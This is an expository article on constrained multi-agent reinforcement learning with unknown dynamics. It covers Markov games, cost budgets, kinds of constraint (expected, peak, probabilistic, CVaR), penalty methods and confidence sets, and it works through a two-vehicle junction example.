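# Constrained multi-agent reinforcement learning under unknown dynamics

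## Agents, costs and budgets: the setting

Constrained multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how several decision-makers, or agents, can learn by trial and error to do well in a shared environment while keeping certain costs within a budget. An agent is whatever picks the actions, such as a car's driving software, a radio transmitter or the controller of a building's heating. The costs count events or resource use that a designer wants to cap, such as collisions or energy drawn from a grid. "Unknown dynamics" means that the agents start without knowing how the environment responds to their actions and must learn this from experience, either in the world or in a simulator.

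Most applications come from engineering. Alatur, He and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games*, start with the example of traffic, where each car aims to reach its destination quickly and no two cars may collide. Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Distributed Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning under Coupled Policies*, simulate a wireless network whose transmitters try to deliver as many packets as they can, each within its own transmission budget. *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026) gives the example of buildings that control their own energy use but share the capacity of one grid.

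### One agent

The multi-agent setting extends the Markov decision process, which models a single agent. At each step, the environment is in some *state*, which describes everything about it that affects what happens next. The agent takes an *action* and receives a number called the *reward*, and the environment moves to a new state. For a car near a junction, the state might include the positions and speeds of nearby traffic, and the actions might be to brake or accelerate.

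The *dynamics*, or transition kernel, are the probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The process is called "Markov" because these probabilities depend only on the present state and action.

A *policy* is a rule for acting. For every state it gives a probability to each available action; a deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action. The *value* of a policy is the total reward it earns in expectation. Over a fixed number of steps $H$, for a policy $\pi$ and reward function $r$, that is

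$$V^{r}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h, a_h)\right].$$

The average is over the starting state and the randomness in both the policy and the dynamics, so a policy's value depends on the environment. For example, the same driving policy has different values on dry roads and on ice.

Some authors let the process run forever and multiply the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 so that the sum stays finite. In *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021) note that $\gamma$ can be read as the probability that the process continues after each step, and $1-\gamma$ as the probability that it stops. The discounted and fixed-horizon conventions rarely lead to different conclusions, and Alatur and colleagues, who use the fixed horizon, say that their results extend easily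 to the discounted case.

In reinforcement learning, the agent does not know $P$ or $r$, so it cannot compute the best policy directly from them. It has to improve its policy using only samples, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state.

### Several agents

With more than one agent, the model becomes a *Markov game*, which mathematicians call a stochastic game. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953, and *Stochastic games* (Solan and Vieille, 2015) describes it as the first general dynamic model of a game. Shapley's result covered two players with opposed interests; *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* credits Fink with extending it to many players and arbitrary payoffs. Researchers in multi-agent learning usually trace their use of the framework to a 1994 paper by Littman.

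At each step of the game, all $n$ agents observe the state $s$. They then act simultaneously, with each agent $i$ picking an action $a_i$, and these actions form the *joint action* $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$. Agent $i$ receives the reward $r_i(s, a)$, and the environment moves to $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$. Each agent's reward and the next state can therefore depend on every agent's action.

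The value of an agent's policy therefore depends on the other agents' policies. The usual notation is $V^{i}(\pi_i, \pi_{-i})$, where $\pi_i$ is agent $i$'s policy and $\pi_{-i}$ stands for the policies of all the others. If the others hold their policies fixed, agent $i$ faces an ordinary Markov decision process in which their behaviour is part of how the environment responds. If they are learning too, that process changes as they update their policies.

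A group of agents can randomise in two ways. In a *product policy*, each agent chooses at random, independently of the others given the state, so the probability of a joint action is the product of the individual probabilities. In a *correlated policy*, the agents' choices can depend on a shared random signal, as drivers' choices do at a traffic light. Hakami and Dehghan (2014), in *Learning Stationary Correlated Equilibria in Constrained General-Sum Stochastic Games*, model the signal as a referee who draws a joint action and tells each agent only its own part. Correlated policies can do everything that product policies can and more, but someone has to supply the signal while the agents are acting.

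### How far interests agree

Markov games differ in how the agents' rewards relate to one another, and much of the theory holds only for some kinds.

In a *cooperative* game, all agents receive the same reward. In a *zero-sum* game, which usually has two players, one player's reward is the other's loss. A *general-sum* game puts no restriction on the rewards, so the agents' interests may align in some ways and conflict in others.

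A *Markov potential game* sits between full agreement and the general case. It has a single function $\Phi$, the potential, that records every agent's gain or loss from changing its own policy:

$$V^{i}(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - V^{i}(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) = \Phi(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - \Phi(\pi_i', \pi_{-i})$$

for every agent $i$, every pair of policies $\pi_i, \pi_i'$ it might choose between, and every choice by the others. Cooperative games are a special case, with the shared value as the potential. But the rewards need not be equal. Leonardos and colleagues show that each agent's value in such a game is the potential plus a term that depends only on what the others do. Another driver's choice of road can make a journey longer, and that loss may sit entirely in the second term; what the potential has to track is the effect of the driver's own choice of road.

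It is hard to tell whether a game belongs to this class by looking at its states one at a time. Leonardos and colleagues construct a Markov potential game that includes states in which the agents' immediate interests are directly opposed. They also construct games in which every state has a potential when taken alone, but the game as a whole does not. Both are possible because actions also influence which states come next, and therefore later rewards.

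### Adding costs and budgets

Designers often discourage collisions by subtracting a penalty from the reward for each one. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against relying on this. An agent that loses 100 points for a collision may still choose to collide if it expects to earn more than that elsewhere, or if the designer set the penalty at the wrong scale. The agent's estimates may also be poor in situations it has rarely encountered. In the conference version of the 2023 paper, Alatur, Ramponi and colleagues (2024) make the milder point that combining several objectives into one reward function is tricky and that a separate constraint is more intuitive.

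The alternative is to keep two accounts. Alongside the reward, each step carries a *cost* $c(s, a)$, a number for whatever the designer wants to limit. A policy has an expected total cost $V^{c}(\pi)$, which comes from the value formula with $c$ in place of $r$. The *budget* is the most that this total may be. A *constrained Markov decision process* is then the problem

$$\max_{\pi} V^{r}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V^{c_j}(\pi) \le \alpha_j \quad \text{for } j = 1, \dots, k,$$

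with $k$ different costs $c_j$ and a budget $\alpha_j$ for each. Later papers generally cite Eitan Altman's 1999 book for this framework. Its original motivation was broader than safety: a network controller, for instance, may want high throughput and short delays, and can maximise one while bounding the other.

A policy whose average cost exceeds a budget is infeasible, however much reward it collects. Because the budget limits only the average, a feasible policy can still exceed it on a particular run. Stricter kinds of constraint exist, and they change the problem considerably.

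A *constrained Markov game* adds costs and budgets to a Markov game. The costs, like the rewards, depend on the joint action. A joint policy is *feasible* if its expected costs stay within every budget under the true dynamics. Budgets may apply to the whole group or to individual agents. *SafeDiSTL* (2026) gives a cooperative team one shared cost and one budget per episode, whereas Hakami and Dehghan give each agent its own cost and limit. Even when agents have their own limits, an agent's cost can depend on what the others do, and then the set of policies it may use also depends on them. Alatur and colleagues write this set as $\Pi_C^i(\pi_{-i})$, the policies of agent $i$ that are feasible in combination with $\pi_{-i}$. In an ordinary Markov game, the other agents affect how good a policy is but not whether it is allowed.

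Constraints entered the theory of stochastic games in the 1990s. Shimkin's *Stochastic Games with Average Cost Constraints* added limits on a player's average costs and analysed zero-sum games in which only one side had to respect them. In 2000, Altman and Adam Shwartz gave the general formulation, in which every player has its own kinds of cost, and conditions under which an equilibrium exists. Defining an equilibrium takes some care when agents can make one another's policies inadmissible. *Anytime-Constrained Equilibria in Polynomial Time* credits Altman and Shwartz with introducing constrained equilibria.

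*Constrained cost-coupled stochastic games with independent state processes* (Altman, Avrachenkov and colleagues, 2008) later studied a special case in which each player alone controls its own Markov chain and cannot see the other players' states or actions. The players affect one another only through costs. The buildings on a shared grid fit a similar pattern. This independence makes the problem easier, but it excludes cases like several robots working around each other, where one agent's action changes another's state.

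Most earlier methods for computing equilibria assumed that the transition probabilities were known, as Hakami and Dehghan observed in 2014 when they proposed an algorithm for constrained games without that assumption. With their algorithm, agents learn a correlated equilibrium from experience, and the learning provably converges in the long run. In 2023, Alatur and colleagues gave what they describe as the first bounds on how much experience is enough to learn a Nash equilibrium, which needs no shared signal, in a constrained potential game with unknown dynamics.

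### Two vehicles at a junction

One small example is enough to show most of the difficulties. Two vehicles approach a junction, and each chooses to go slow or fast. They share a single reward, which depends on both choices:

| | Vehicle 2 slow | Vehicle 2 fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Vehicle 1 slow** | 3 | 2 |
| **Vehicle 1 fast** | 2 | 4 |

If both agents go fast, they collide with probability $p$, whose true value is 0.2. Otherwise they cannot collide. A collision has a cost of 1 and does not change the reward. The budget is 0.1 expected collisions per crossing.

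The payoffs come from a counterexample by Alatur and colleagues. Their game has no vehicles and no randomness in the environment. The agents incur a cost of 1 whenever both choose their second action, and the budget is 1/2. The example here adds a collision probability $p$, which the agents may not know. With $p = 0.2$ and a budget of 0.1, the feasible policies are the same as in the original game.

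The game starts in the state "approaching" and moves to either "crossed" or "collided". If both vehicles go fast, it moves to "collided" with probability $p$ and to "crossed" with probability $1-p$. After any other joint action, it always moves to "crossed". The dynamics consist of these transition probabilities, so $p$ determines them completely. The game is cooperative and therefore a potential game.

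Let $x$ be the probability that vehicle 1 goes fast and $y$ the probability that vehicle 2 does, each choosing independently. This is a product policy, and the two numbers describe it completely. Both vehicles go slow with probability $(1-x)(1-y)$ and both go fast with probability $xy$. They mismatch with probability $x(1-y) + (1-x)y$. Multiplying each probability by its payoff and adding up gives the expected reward:

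$$3(1-x)(1-y) + 4xy + 2\big[x(1-y) + (1-x)y\big] = 3 - x - y + 3xy.$$

The expected cost is the probability that both go fast times the probability that this ends in a collision, which is $pxy$. Under the true dynamics the constraint is $0.2\,xy \le 0.1$, so the feasible policies are those with

$$xy \le \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

A few policies show how reward and cost move together:

| $x$ | $y$ | Expected reward | Expected cost | Feasible? |
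|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | yes |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.75 | 0.05 | yes |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 3.07 | 0.098 | yes |
| 1 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.1 | yes, exactly at the budget |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.2 | no |

Without the constraint, both vehicles would always go fast and earn 4. With it, they must sometimes go slow, and because they choose independently, their choices can mismatch. If each goes fast with probability 0.5, they mismatch half the time and earn less on average than if both always went slow. If each goes fast with probability 0.7, they earn slightly more than by always going slow, but use nearly the whole budget.

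What one vehicle may do also depends on how often the other goes fast. If vehicle 2 goes fast no more than half the time, vehicle 1 is unrestricted. If vehicle 2 always goes fast, vehicle 1 may go fast at most half the time.

(No real junction would tolerate one collision in ten crossings. The numbers are there to keep the arithmetic easy.)

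## What a constraint can require, and of whom

The junction has a single cost, and the budget limits its average. Constraints in other problems differ in which agents' behaviour the cost depends on and in what condition the cost must meet for a policy to be feasible. These two choices are independent, so a limit on one drone's altitude might apply at every instant or only on average, and so might a limit on a whole fleet's energy use.

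### Whose behaviour counts

The easiest constraints to handle concern one agent's own conduct. Write $s_i$ for the part of the state that describes agent $i$, such as its position or battery charge. The constraint is then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H} c_i(s_{i,h}, a_{i,h})\right] \le \alpha_i.$$

A radio transmitter with its own transmission budget has a constraint of this kind, and so does a delivery robot that has to save its battery. Other agents may still influence $s_i$, even though their actions don't appear in the agent's cost function. For example, if other robots block a corridor and the delivery robot has to go round, its expected battery use rises.

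More generally, each agent can bear its own cost while that cost depends on everyone:

$$V^{c_i}(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) \le \alpha_i \quad \text{for every agent } i.$$

Suppose vehicle 2 at the junction is a motorcycle, and a collision has a cost of 3 for its rider and 1 for the other driver. Each vehicle has a budget of 0.1. Vehicle 1's constraint is still $0.2\,xy \le 0.1$, but vehicle 2's is $0.6\,xy \le 0.1$, so a joint policy is feasible only if $xy \le 1/6$. The constraints do not determine which of the two should slow down.

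A designer can also pool the individual costs and limit their average. *DeCOM* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2023) does this for a simulated ride-hailing fleet of 500 vehicles, using about a million real orders from Chengdu. Each driver's "unfairness" cost is the squared gap between that driver's income and the average income, so it changes whenever another driver gets a good fare. A pooled limit can be met even when one agent's cost exceeds it. For example, two agents with expected costs of 0.2 and 0 meet a pooled limit of 0.1, but the first would break an individual limit of 0.1.

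Finally, all the agents may share one cost, with the constraint $V^{c}(\pi) \le \alpha$. The original junction works this way. So does a team of robots carrying a rigid payload, the main example in *SafeDiSTL*: if the payload hits an obstacle, it is hard to say which robot did it. (Splitting such a cost among the agents is a learning problem in its own right, and it comes up again with the primal-dual algorithms.)

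Agents with different goals can be subject to the same constraint. *Interpreting Primal-Dual Algorithms for Constrained Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Tabas, Zamzam and Zhang, 2023) considers buildings that each try to keep their occupants comfortable at low cost. The buildings all draw power through one connection to the grid, and the voltage there must stay within limits. The paper leaves open how fairly the burden is shared, since some agents may give up more than others to satisfy the constraint.

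A constraint is *coupled* if its cost depends on what several agents do together. Coupled constraints include those on shared costs, pooled costs and individual costs that depend on every agent's actions.

### What must hold

The constraints so far all limit an expected total cost, $\mathbb{E}[C] \le \alpha$, where $C = \sum_h c_h$ is the sum of the step costs $c_h$ over one episode, a single run of the process from start to finish.

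This form is popular in large part because it is convenient. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) point out in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that expected cost has the same additive structure as expected reward. For any weight $\lambda$ on the cost, $V^{r - \lambda c}(\pi) = V^{r}(\pi) - \lambda V^{c}(\pi)$, provided that reward and cost are discounted in the same way. An algorithm built to maximise reward can therefore handle the constraint by subtracting a weighted cost from the reward.

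Convenience is no guarantee that the average is the right thing to limit. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car, which must not use more energy than its battery holds before it reaches a charging station. If the car meets this limit only on average, it will sometimes stop on the road. What the driver wants is

$$P(C \le \alpha) = 1,$$

a limit on the total that holds on every trip. Wachi and colleagues show how to turn this into a rule for single steps. The agent keeps track of its remaining budget, and no step may cost more than what is left. The limit on each step then depends on what the agent has already spent.

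Other limits apply at every step from the outset. They have the form

$$c_h \le d \quad \text{for every step } h, \text{ with probability } 1.$$

Gattami (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning of Markov Decision Processes with Peak Constraints*, calls a constraint that must hold at every step a peak constraint; others call it state-wise or instantaneous. For example, a drone may have to stay between a minimum and a maximum altitude. Gattami's example is a wireless system that saves power but must always deliver a minimum quality of service. He observes that a peak constraint amounts to a list of permitted actions for each state. An agent that knows the list can learn in the ordinary way using only those actions, but an agent that has to discover the list by trying actions will break the limit along the way.

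With several agents, whether an action is permitted can also depend on what the others are doing at the same moment. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium* (Li and Azizan, 2024) stresses that a state can satisfy the limit when a violation is already unavoidable. For example, a car travelling at 50 km/h one metre from a wall has not hit it yet but cannot stop in time. The agents must therefore stay within a smaller region, called a *controlled invariant set*, in which they can remain indefinitely without breaking the limit. Li and Azizan test whether a state belongs to this set by following a joint policy from that state and recording the smallest safety margin reached. If the margin never becomes negative, the state is safe under that policy.

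Wachi and colleagues separately list a weaker version of the per-step limit, $\mathbb{E}[c_h] \le d_h$, which averages the cost at each step over episodes. With a speed limit of 50, a car that drives at 100 on half its trips and stands still on the other half would satisfy this version.

Between a limit on the average and a limit without exceptions lies a limit on the *probability* of a bad episode:

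$$P(\text{at least one unsafe step}) \le \delta.$$

*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a power grid whose operator accepts only a small chance of a blackout. One can also define a bad episode as one whose total cost $C$ exceeds a threshold $\eta$. The constraint is then $P(C > \eta) \le \delta$, where $\delta$ is the highest acceptable probability of a bad episode.

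Probability constraints are hard to handle directly, so researchers often replace them with expected totals. Wachi and colleagues describe a replacement that errs on the safe side. The chance of at least one unsafe step is never more than the sum of the chances at each step, and this sum is the expected number of unsafe steps:

$$P(\text{at least one unsafe step}) \le \sum_{h} P(s_h \text{ is unsafe}) = \mathbb{E}[\text{number of unsafe steps}].$$

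Keeping the expected number of violations below $\delta$ is therefore sufficient to satisfy the probability constraint, but may not be necessary. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise notes that an expected-cost constraint can imply the probability constraint without being equivalent to it. How much stricter the expected-number constraint is depends on whether violations cluster. If a vehicle makes ten independent crossings a day with a 1% chance of collision at each, the expected number of collisions is 0.1 and the chance of at least one is about 0.096, so the expected-number constraint is only slightly stricter.

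Averaging over time, by contrast, can make a constraint too weak. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) replaces the probability constraint with a condition on the average chance of being safe across the steps, and shows that this condition is necessary but not sufficient for the original constraint. For example, a policy that is unsafe for exactly one step in every 100-step episode is safe 99% of the time, but every episode contains a violation. The paper proposes tightening the limit by a margin that depends on how long the system has to stay safe.

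The last type of constraint limits the average of the worst episodes. Its usual form is the *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR:

$$\text{CVaR}_{\beta}(C) \le d.$$

With $\beta = 0.95$, CVaR is the average cost of the worst 5% of episodes. If that average is at most $d$, no more than 5% of episodes can cost more than $d$. *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Control for Interacting Agents under Logical Constraints* (2025) therefore uses CVaR as a conservative, more tractable substitute for a probability constraint. A designer may also want to limit the cost of the worst episodes for its own sake. In *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025), a simulated robot learns to steer past obstacles under a CVaR limit on its velocity. It receives no collision cost during training and has to avoid collisions by controlling its speed.

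### Two policies with the same average

Suppose one policy, "scattered", causes a single collision in 10% of episodes, and another, "clustered", causes ten collisions in 1% of episodes. Neither causes collisions in its other episodes.

| | Scattered | Clustered |
|---|---|---|
| Expected collisions per episode | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Probability of any collision | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Average collisions in the worst 5% of episodes | 1 | 2 |
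| Free of collisions at every step? | no | no |

A budget on the expected total treats the two policies alike. If the designer allows at most a 5% chance of a collision, only the clustered policy passes. If the designer instead limits the average over the worst 5% of episodes (the CVaR) to 1.5 collisions, only the scattered policy passes. The stricter-sounding constraints therefore can't be ranked from lax to safe, because a probability constraint ignores how severe a bad episode is, while the CVaR limit in this example puts severity first.

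At the junction, most of this disappears. A crossing involves at most one collision, so the expected number of collisions and the probability of a collision are both $0.2\,xy$. A limit of 0.1 on either leaves the condition at $xy \le 1/2$. In the worst 10% of crossings, the average number of collisions is $2xy$ as long as $xy$ is at most 1/2, so limiting that average to 0.5 gives $xy \le 1/4$. A strict rule against collisions gives

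$$xy = 0,$$

which means that at least one vehicle must always go slow. The best reward is then 3, with both going slow, compared with 3.07 when each goes fast with probability 0.7. The strict rule also needs less knowledge of the dynamics. To apply it, the vehicles only have to know that $p$ is above zero, whereas the budget of 0.1 requires them to know how large $p$ is.

Researchers disagree about how strictly constraints should be enforced. Li and Azizan argue that constraints in real deployments must hold at every step, because any violation could be catastrophic. Tabas and colleagues consider this too difficult in a random system, and in some cases too conservative. Each position is reasonable for some systems, depending largely on whether a completely safe action exists. At the junction one does, and using it sacrifices little performance. For a drone in gusty wind, every policy may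 carry some chance of leaving the altitude corridor, in which case no policy would satisfy the strict constraint.

### Constraints on roads, in grids and in the air

Real systems often have several constraints of different kinds. Kushwaha and colleagues discuss examples from driving, altitude control and power grids. These examples involve a single controller, but they fit the multi-agent classification easily.

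| Case | Whose behaviour counts | What must hold | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone's altitude corridor | its own | limit at every step | Kushwaha and colleagues |
| Minimum distance between cars | both cars' | limit at every step | Kushwaha and colleagues |
| Voltage in a power grid | everyone connected | limit at every step | Kushwaha and colleagues |
| Blackout | everyone connected | bound on the probability of failure | Kushwaha and colleagues |
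| Communication load in a drone swarm | the whole swarm's | expected total | Kushwaha and colleagues |
| Mismatch between idle taxis and orders | the whole fleet's | expected total | Yang and colleagues |
| Payload hitting an obstacle | the whole team's | expected size of the worst violation | *SafeDiSTL* |

The rows describe what the designer wants, but an algorithm may enforce something weaker, as with the buildings that share a voltage limit.

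### What the usual penalty enforces

Most algorithms for constrained multi-agent learning add a penalty to the reward. Tabas and colleagues asked what this penalty achieves once training has settled. In their model, a function $C(x)$ measures how far state $x$ is beyond the limit. It is positive when the system is unsafe and zero or negative when it is safe. This $C$ measures a single state, unlike the episode total above. Each agent receives its own reward minus $\lambda C(x)$, where $\lambda$ is a *Lagrange multiplier*, a weight that rises while the agents exceed the limit and falls while they stay within it.

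If training reaches a fixed point, the discounted average of $C$ is at most zero. To interpret this, Tabas and colleagues use the *occupancy measure*, which records how often a policy visits each state, giving more weight to early visits:

$$\mu(x) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, p_t(x),$$

where $p_t(x)$ is the probability (or, for continuous states, the density) of being in state $x$ at step $t$. With $\gamma = 0.95$, it mostly describes the first twenty or so steps. The penalty therefore enforces

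$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mu}[C(x)] \le 0.$$

A constraint on the average is a weak notion of safety, since safe moments can offset unsafe ones. If the voltage is 4 volts above the limit half the time and 4 volts below it the other half, the average voltage equals the limit and the constraint holds.

The proposed change is small. Tabas and colleagues keep the training method and replace $C(x)$ in the penalty. One replacement is $\mathbb{1}[C(x) \ge a] - \delta$, where the first term is 1 if the state exceeds the limit by at least a tolerance $a$, and 0 otherwise. The average of such a term is a probability, so training now enforces

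$$P_{x \sim \mu}\big(C(x) \ge a\big) \le \delta.$$

A large safety margin at one moment no longer cancels a violation at another. (For several limits, the paper aims to bound the chance of breaking any of them, but the condition as printed is met only when the agents exceed all of them at once. This looks like a slip; the condition should be that they exceed at least one.)

The other replacement is $\max\{C(x) - a,\, 0\} - \delta$, which also takes account of how large a violation is. It guarantees that

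$$\text{CVaR}_{\beta}(C) \le a + \frac{\delta}{1-\beta},$$

with the CVaR again taken over $\mu$. With $a = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.9$, for example, the worst tenth of moments average at most 1.5 beyond the limit. The bound is tight only if $a$ equals the level at which the worst tenth begins, which nobody knows in advance. Tabas and colleagues estimated it by first training once with $a = 0$.

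Both penalties were tested in a simulation with two agents moving on a plane. Each agent had a landmark to reach, but the pair could not reach both landmarks without breaking a joint limit on their positions. The agents first learned to head for the landmarks and then to back off. Over five training runs, the first replacement kept the probability of a violation closer to its target of 0.1 than the original penalty did. In the CVaR test, the original penalty was too cautious: it kept risk low but also reduced rewards. A limit on the average can therefore be too loose or too cautious.

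Because $\lambda$ changes during training, an agent's estimates of its penalised reward keep going out of date. Tabas and colleagues also had the agents estimate future reward and future cost separately and combine them using the current $\lambda$. With this change, the agents found safer policies throughout training.

The new guarantees still apply to individual moments rather than whole episodes. If each collision lasts one step and the collisions come equally early, the scattered and clustered policies spend the same share of time in collision, and the near-term probability constraint does not distinguish between them. To limit the probability of a bad episode, a designer can assign a cost of 1 to the first collision and 0 to later ones. Without discounting, the expected total cost then equals the probability of at least one collision. This requires the agents' training to keep track of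 whether a collision has already happened. *SafeDiSTL* uses a similar method for severity, adding a cost only when a violation exceeds the worst one so far, and only for the excess. If a payload overlaps an obstacle by 2, then 5, then 3 centimetres, the costs are 2, 3 and 0, which add up to the worst overlap.

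## Why unknown dynamics make the permitted policies unknown

A designer can write down a cost function and a budget without knowing how the environment behaves. At the junction, for example, a collision costs 1 and the budget is 0.1 per crossing. But whether a policy keeps to that budget depends on how often it leads to a collision, which depends on the dynamics. Maddux and Kamgarpour (2023) state in *Multi-Agent Learning in Contextual Games under Unknown Constraints* that the constraints on policies in constrained multi-agent reinforcement learning are a function of the unknown dynamics, so the agents do not know the constraints either.

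### Expected cost as a sum over visits

With a single agent and a fixed number of steps $H$, the occupancy measure needs no discounting, and it can record actions as well as states:

$$q_h^{\pi}(s,a) = P(s_h = s,\ a_h = a).$$

Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, derive the expected cost from it in two moves. The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, so each step can be treated separately. The expected cost at one step is then every possible cost multiplied by the probability of incurring it:

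$$V^{c}(\pi) = \sum_{h} \mathbb{E}[c(s_h,a_h)] = \sum_{h,s,a} q_h^{\pi}(s,a)\, c(s,a).$$

The designer supplies $c$. The dynamics enter only through $q$.

Not every table of numbers $q$ is an occupancy measure, because an agent can only be in a state if it arrived there from somewhere. For every state $s$ and every step after the first,

$$\sum_a q_h(s,a) = \sum_{s',a'} P(s \mid s',a')\, q_{h-1}(s',a').$$

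The left side is the probability of being in $s$ at step $h$, and the right side sums the probabilities of all the ways of getting there. Together with the starting distribution and the requirement that no entry is negative, these flow equations describe exactly the occupancy measures that some policy can produce. Each $q$ determines the policy through $\pi_h(a \mid s) = q_h(s,a) / \sum_b q_h(s,b)$, and in states the policy never reaches, any choice will do. Choosing a policy therefore amounts to choosing a $q$ that satisfies these constraints.

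The expected reward, the expected cost and the flow equations are all linear in $q$, so for one agent with known dynamics, finding the best feasible policy is a *linear program*, a standard kind of problem that computers solve efficiently. The usual method for unconstrained problems, working backwards from the last step and picking the best action in each state, fails here because whether a costly action is worth taking in one state depends on how much of the budget the policy uses in the others.

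The budget condition $\sum q\,c \le \alpha$ contains only numbers the designer chose. The unknown numbers are all in the flow equations. To see this at the junction, charge the cost in the state "collided" and suppose for a moment that a single controller drives both vehicles. Let $q_{FF}$ be the probability that both go fast. Then

$$q_{\text{collided}} = p\,q_{FF} \qquad \text{and} \qquad q_{\text{collided}} \le 0.1.$$

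Checking the second condition requires no knowledge of traffic, but the first depends on $p$. Together they imply $q_{FF} \le 0.1/p$. The best policy sends both vehicles fast as often as this bound allows and both slow otherwise, which earns $3 + q_{FF}$. With the true value $p = 0.2$, both vehicles go fast half the time and the reward is 3.5. If $p$ were 0.1, both could always go fast, and if it were 0.4, both could go fast only a quarter of the time.

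Many optimisation methods handle a constraint by *projection*. They take a step that improves the reward and, if it ends outside the permitted set, move to the nearest point inside. Suppose a step raises $q_{FF}$ from 0.45 to 0.7. Projection brings it back to 0.5 if $p = 0.2$, but to 0.4 if $p = 0.25$, so a controller that does not know $p$ cannot compute the projection. *Provably Efficient Generalized Lagrangian Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem in a game between two players with opposed interests. Its update needs the set of occupancy measures that each player can produce under the true transitions. Neither player knows those transitions, so the method uses a larger set estimated from past play.

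Penalty methods, which include a penalty for the cost in the objective, have the same problem. Gattami, Bai and Aggarwal (2019) observe in *Reinforcement Learning for Constrained and Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* that if an agent does not know the dynamics and rewards, it does not know the penalized objective either.

An agent can estimate the cost of a single policy without knowing the dynamics by running the policy many times and averaging the costs. But it has to use the policy before it can find out whether the policy was permitted, and it has to start again whenever learning changes the policy. Estimating the dynamics makes better use of the data, because every crossing in which both vehicles go fast gives information about $p$, whichever policy produced it, and $p$ determines the cost of every other policy.

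For two vehicles that choose independently, the same formulas hold with joint actions in place of single ones. *On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Huang and Zhou, 2024) shows that independence adds a quadratic condition on $q$, which makes the set non-convex and complicates the later use of Lagrange multipliers.

### What 200 trials reveal

Suppose the vehicles have both gone fast 200 times, preferably in a simulator, and have collided 40 times. The estimate of $p$ is $\hat p = 40/200 = 0.2$, which happens to be correct, though the vehicles have no way of knowing that. Hoeffding's inequality says how far off such an estimate may be. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

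$$|\hat p - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of trials. For $n = 200$ and $\delta = 0.05$ the margin is 0.096, so the 95% interval for $p$ runs from about 0.104 to 0.296.

This interval is a simple *confidence set*, a collection of dynamics that are compatible with the data. In a larger problem, the set contains an interval for each transition probability. Write $F(P)$ for the policies that are feasible under dynamics $P$, and $\mathcal{P}$ for the confidence set. The *optimistic* set contains every policy that is feasible under at least one plausible model, and the *pessimistic* set only those that are feasible under all of them. If $\mathcal{P}$ contains the true dynamics $P^*$, then

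$$\bigcap_{P \in \mathcal{P}} F(P) \;\subseteq\; F(P^*) \;\subseteq\; \bigcup_{P \in \mathcal{P}} F(P).$$

At the junction, with independent vehicles again, the optimistic set is $xy \le 0.1/0.104 \approx 0.96$, the pessimistic set is $xy \le 0.1/0.296 \approx 0.34$, and the true limit is 0.5. The policy in which each vehicle goes fast with probability 0.7 has $xy = 0.49$, so it is feasible, but 200 trials are not enough to confirm it. A policy with $xy = 0.96$ is in the optimistic set, but its true expected cost is 0.19, almost twice the budget.

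More trials bring the two sets together, though slowly. This table assumes that exactly a fifth of the trials end in a collision:

| Joint fast trials | 95% interval for $p$ | Optimistic limit on $xy$ | Pessimistic limit on $xy$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.008 to 0.392 | 1 (no restriction) | 0.26 |
| 200 | 0.104 to 0.296 | 0.96 | 0.34 |
| 2,000 | 0.170 to 0.230 | 0.59 | 0.43 |
| 20,000 | 0.190 to 0.210 | 0.53 | 0.48 |

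An optimistic learner chooses from the larger set and uses the resulting data to correct its choices, while a pessimistic learner stays in the smaller set and accepts a lower reward.

One reason to be optimistic about safety is that the best estimate of the dynamics may leave no feasible policy, as HasanzadeZonuzy, Bura and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning with Safety Constraints*. For example, a robot's safest route might have a collision probability of 0.09, against a budget of 0.1. If an unlucky sample puts that probability at 0.12, the estimated problem has no solution, even though the real one does. HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues therefore search over all the models in the confidence set, which includes the true model with high probability. When it does, the search has a solution. Efroni and colleagues similarly require the truly optimal policy to remain among the candidates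 in every episode.

For one agent, searching over policies and plausible dynamics together is still a linear program. Efroni and colleagues use a finer occupancy measure, $z_h(s,a,s') = P(s' \mid s,a)\,q_h(s,a)$, which also records the next state. If the data put $P(s' \mid s,a)$ at no more than $u$, the condition becomes

$$z_h(s,a,s') \le u \sum_{y} z_h(s,a,y),$$

which is linear in $z$. The price is a bigger problem, in which the number of variables grows with the square of the number of states.

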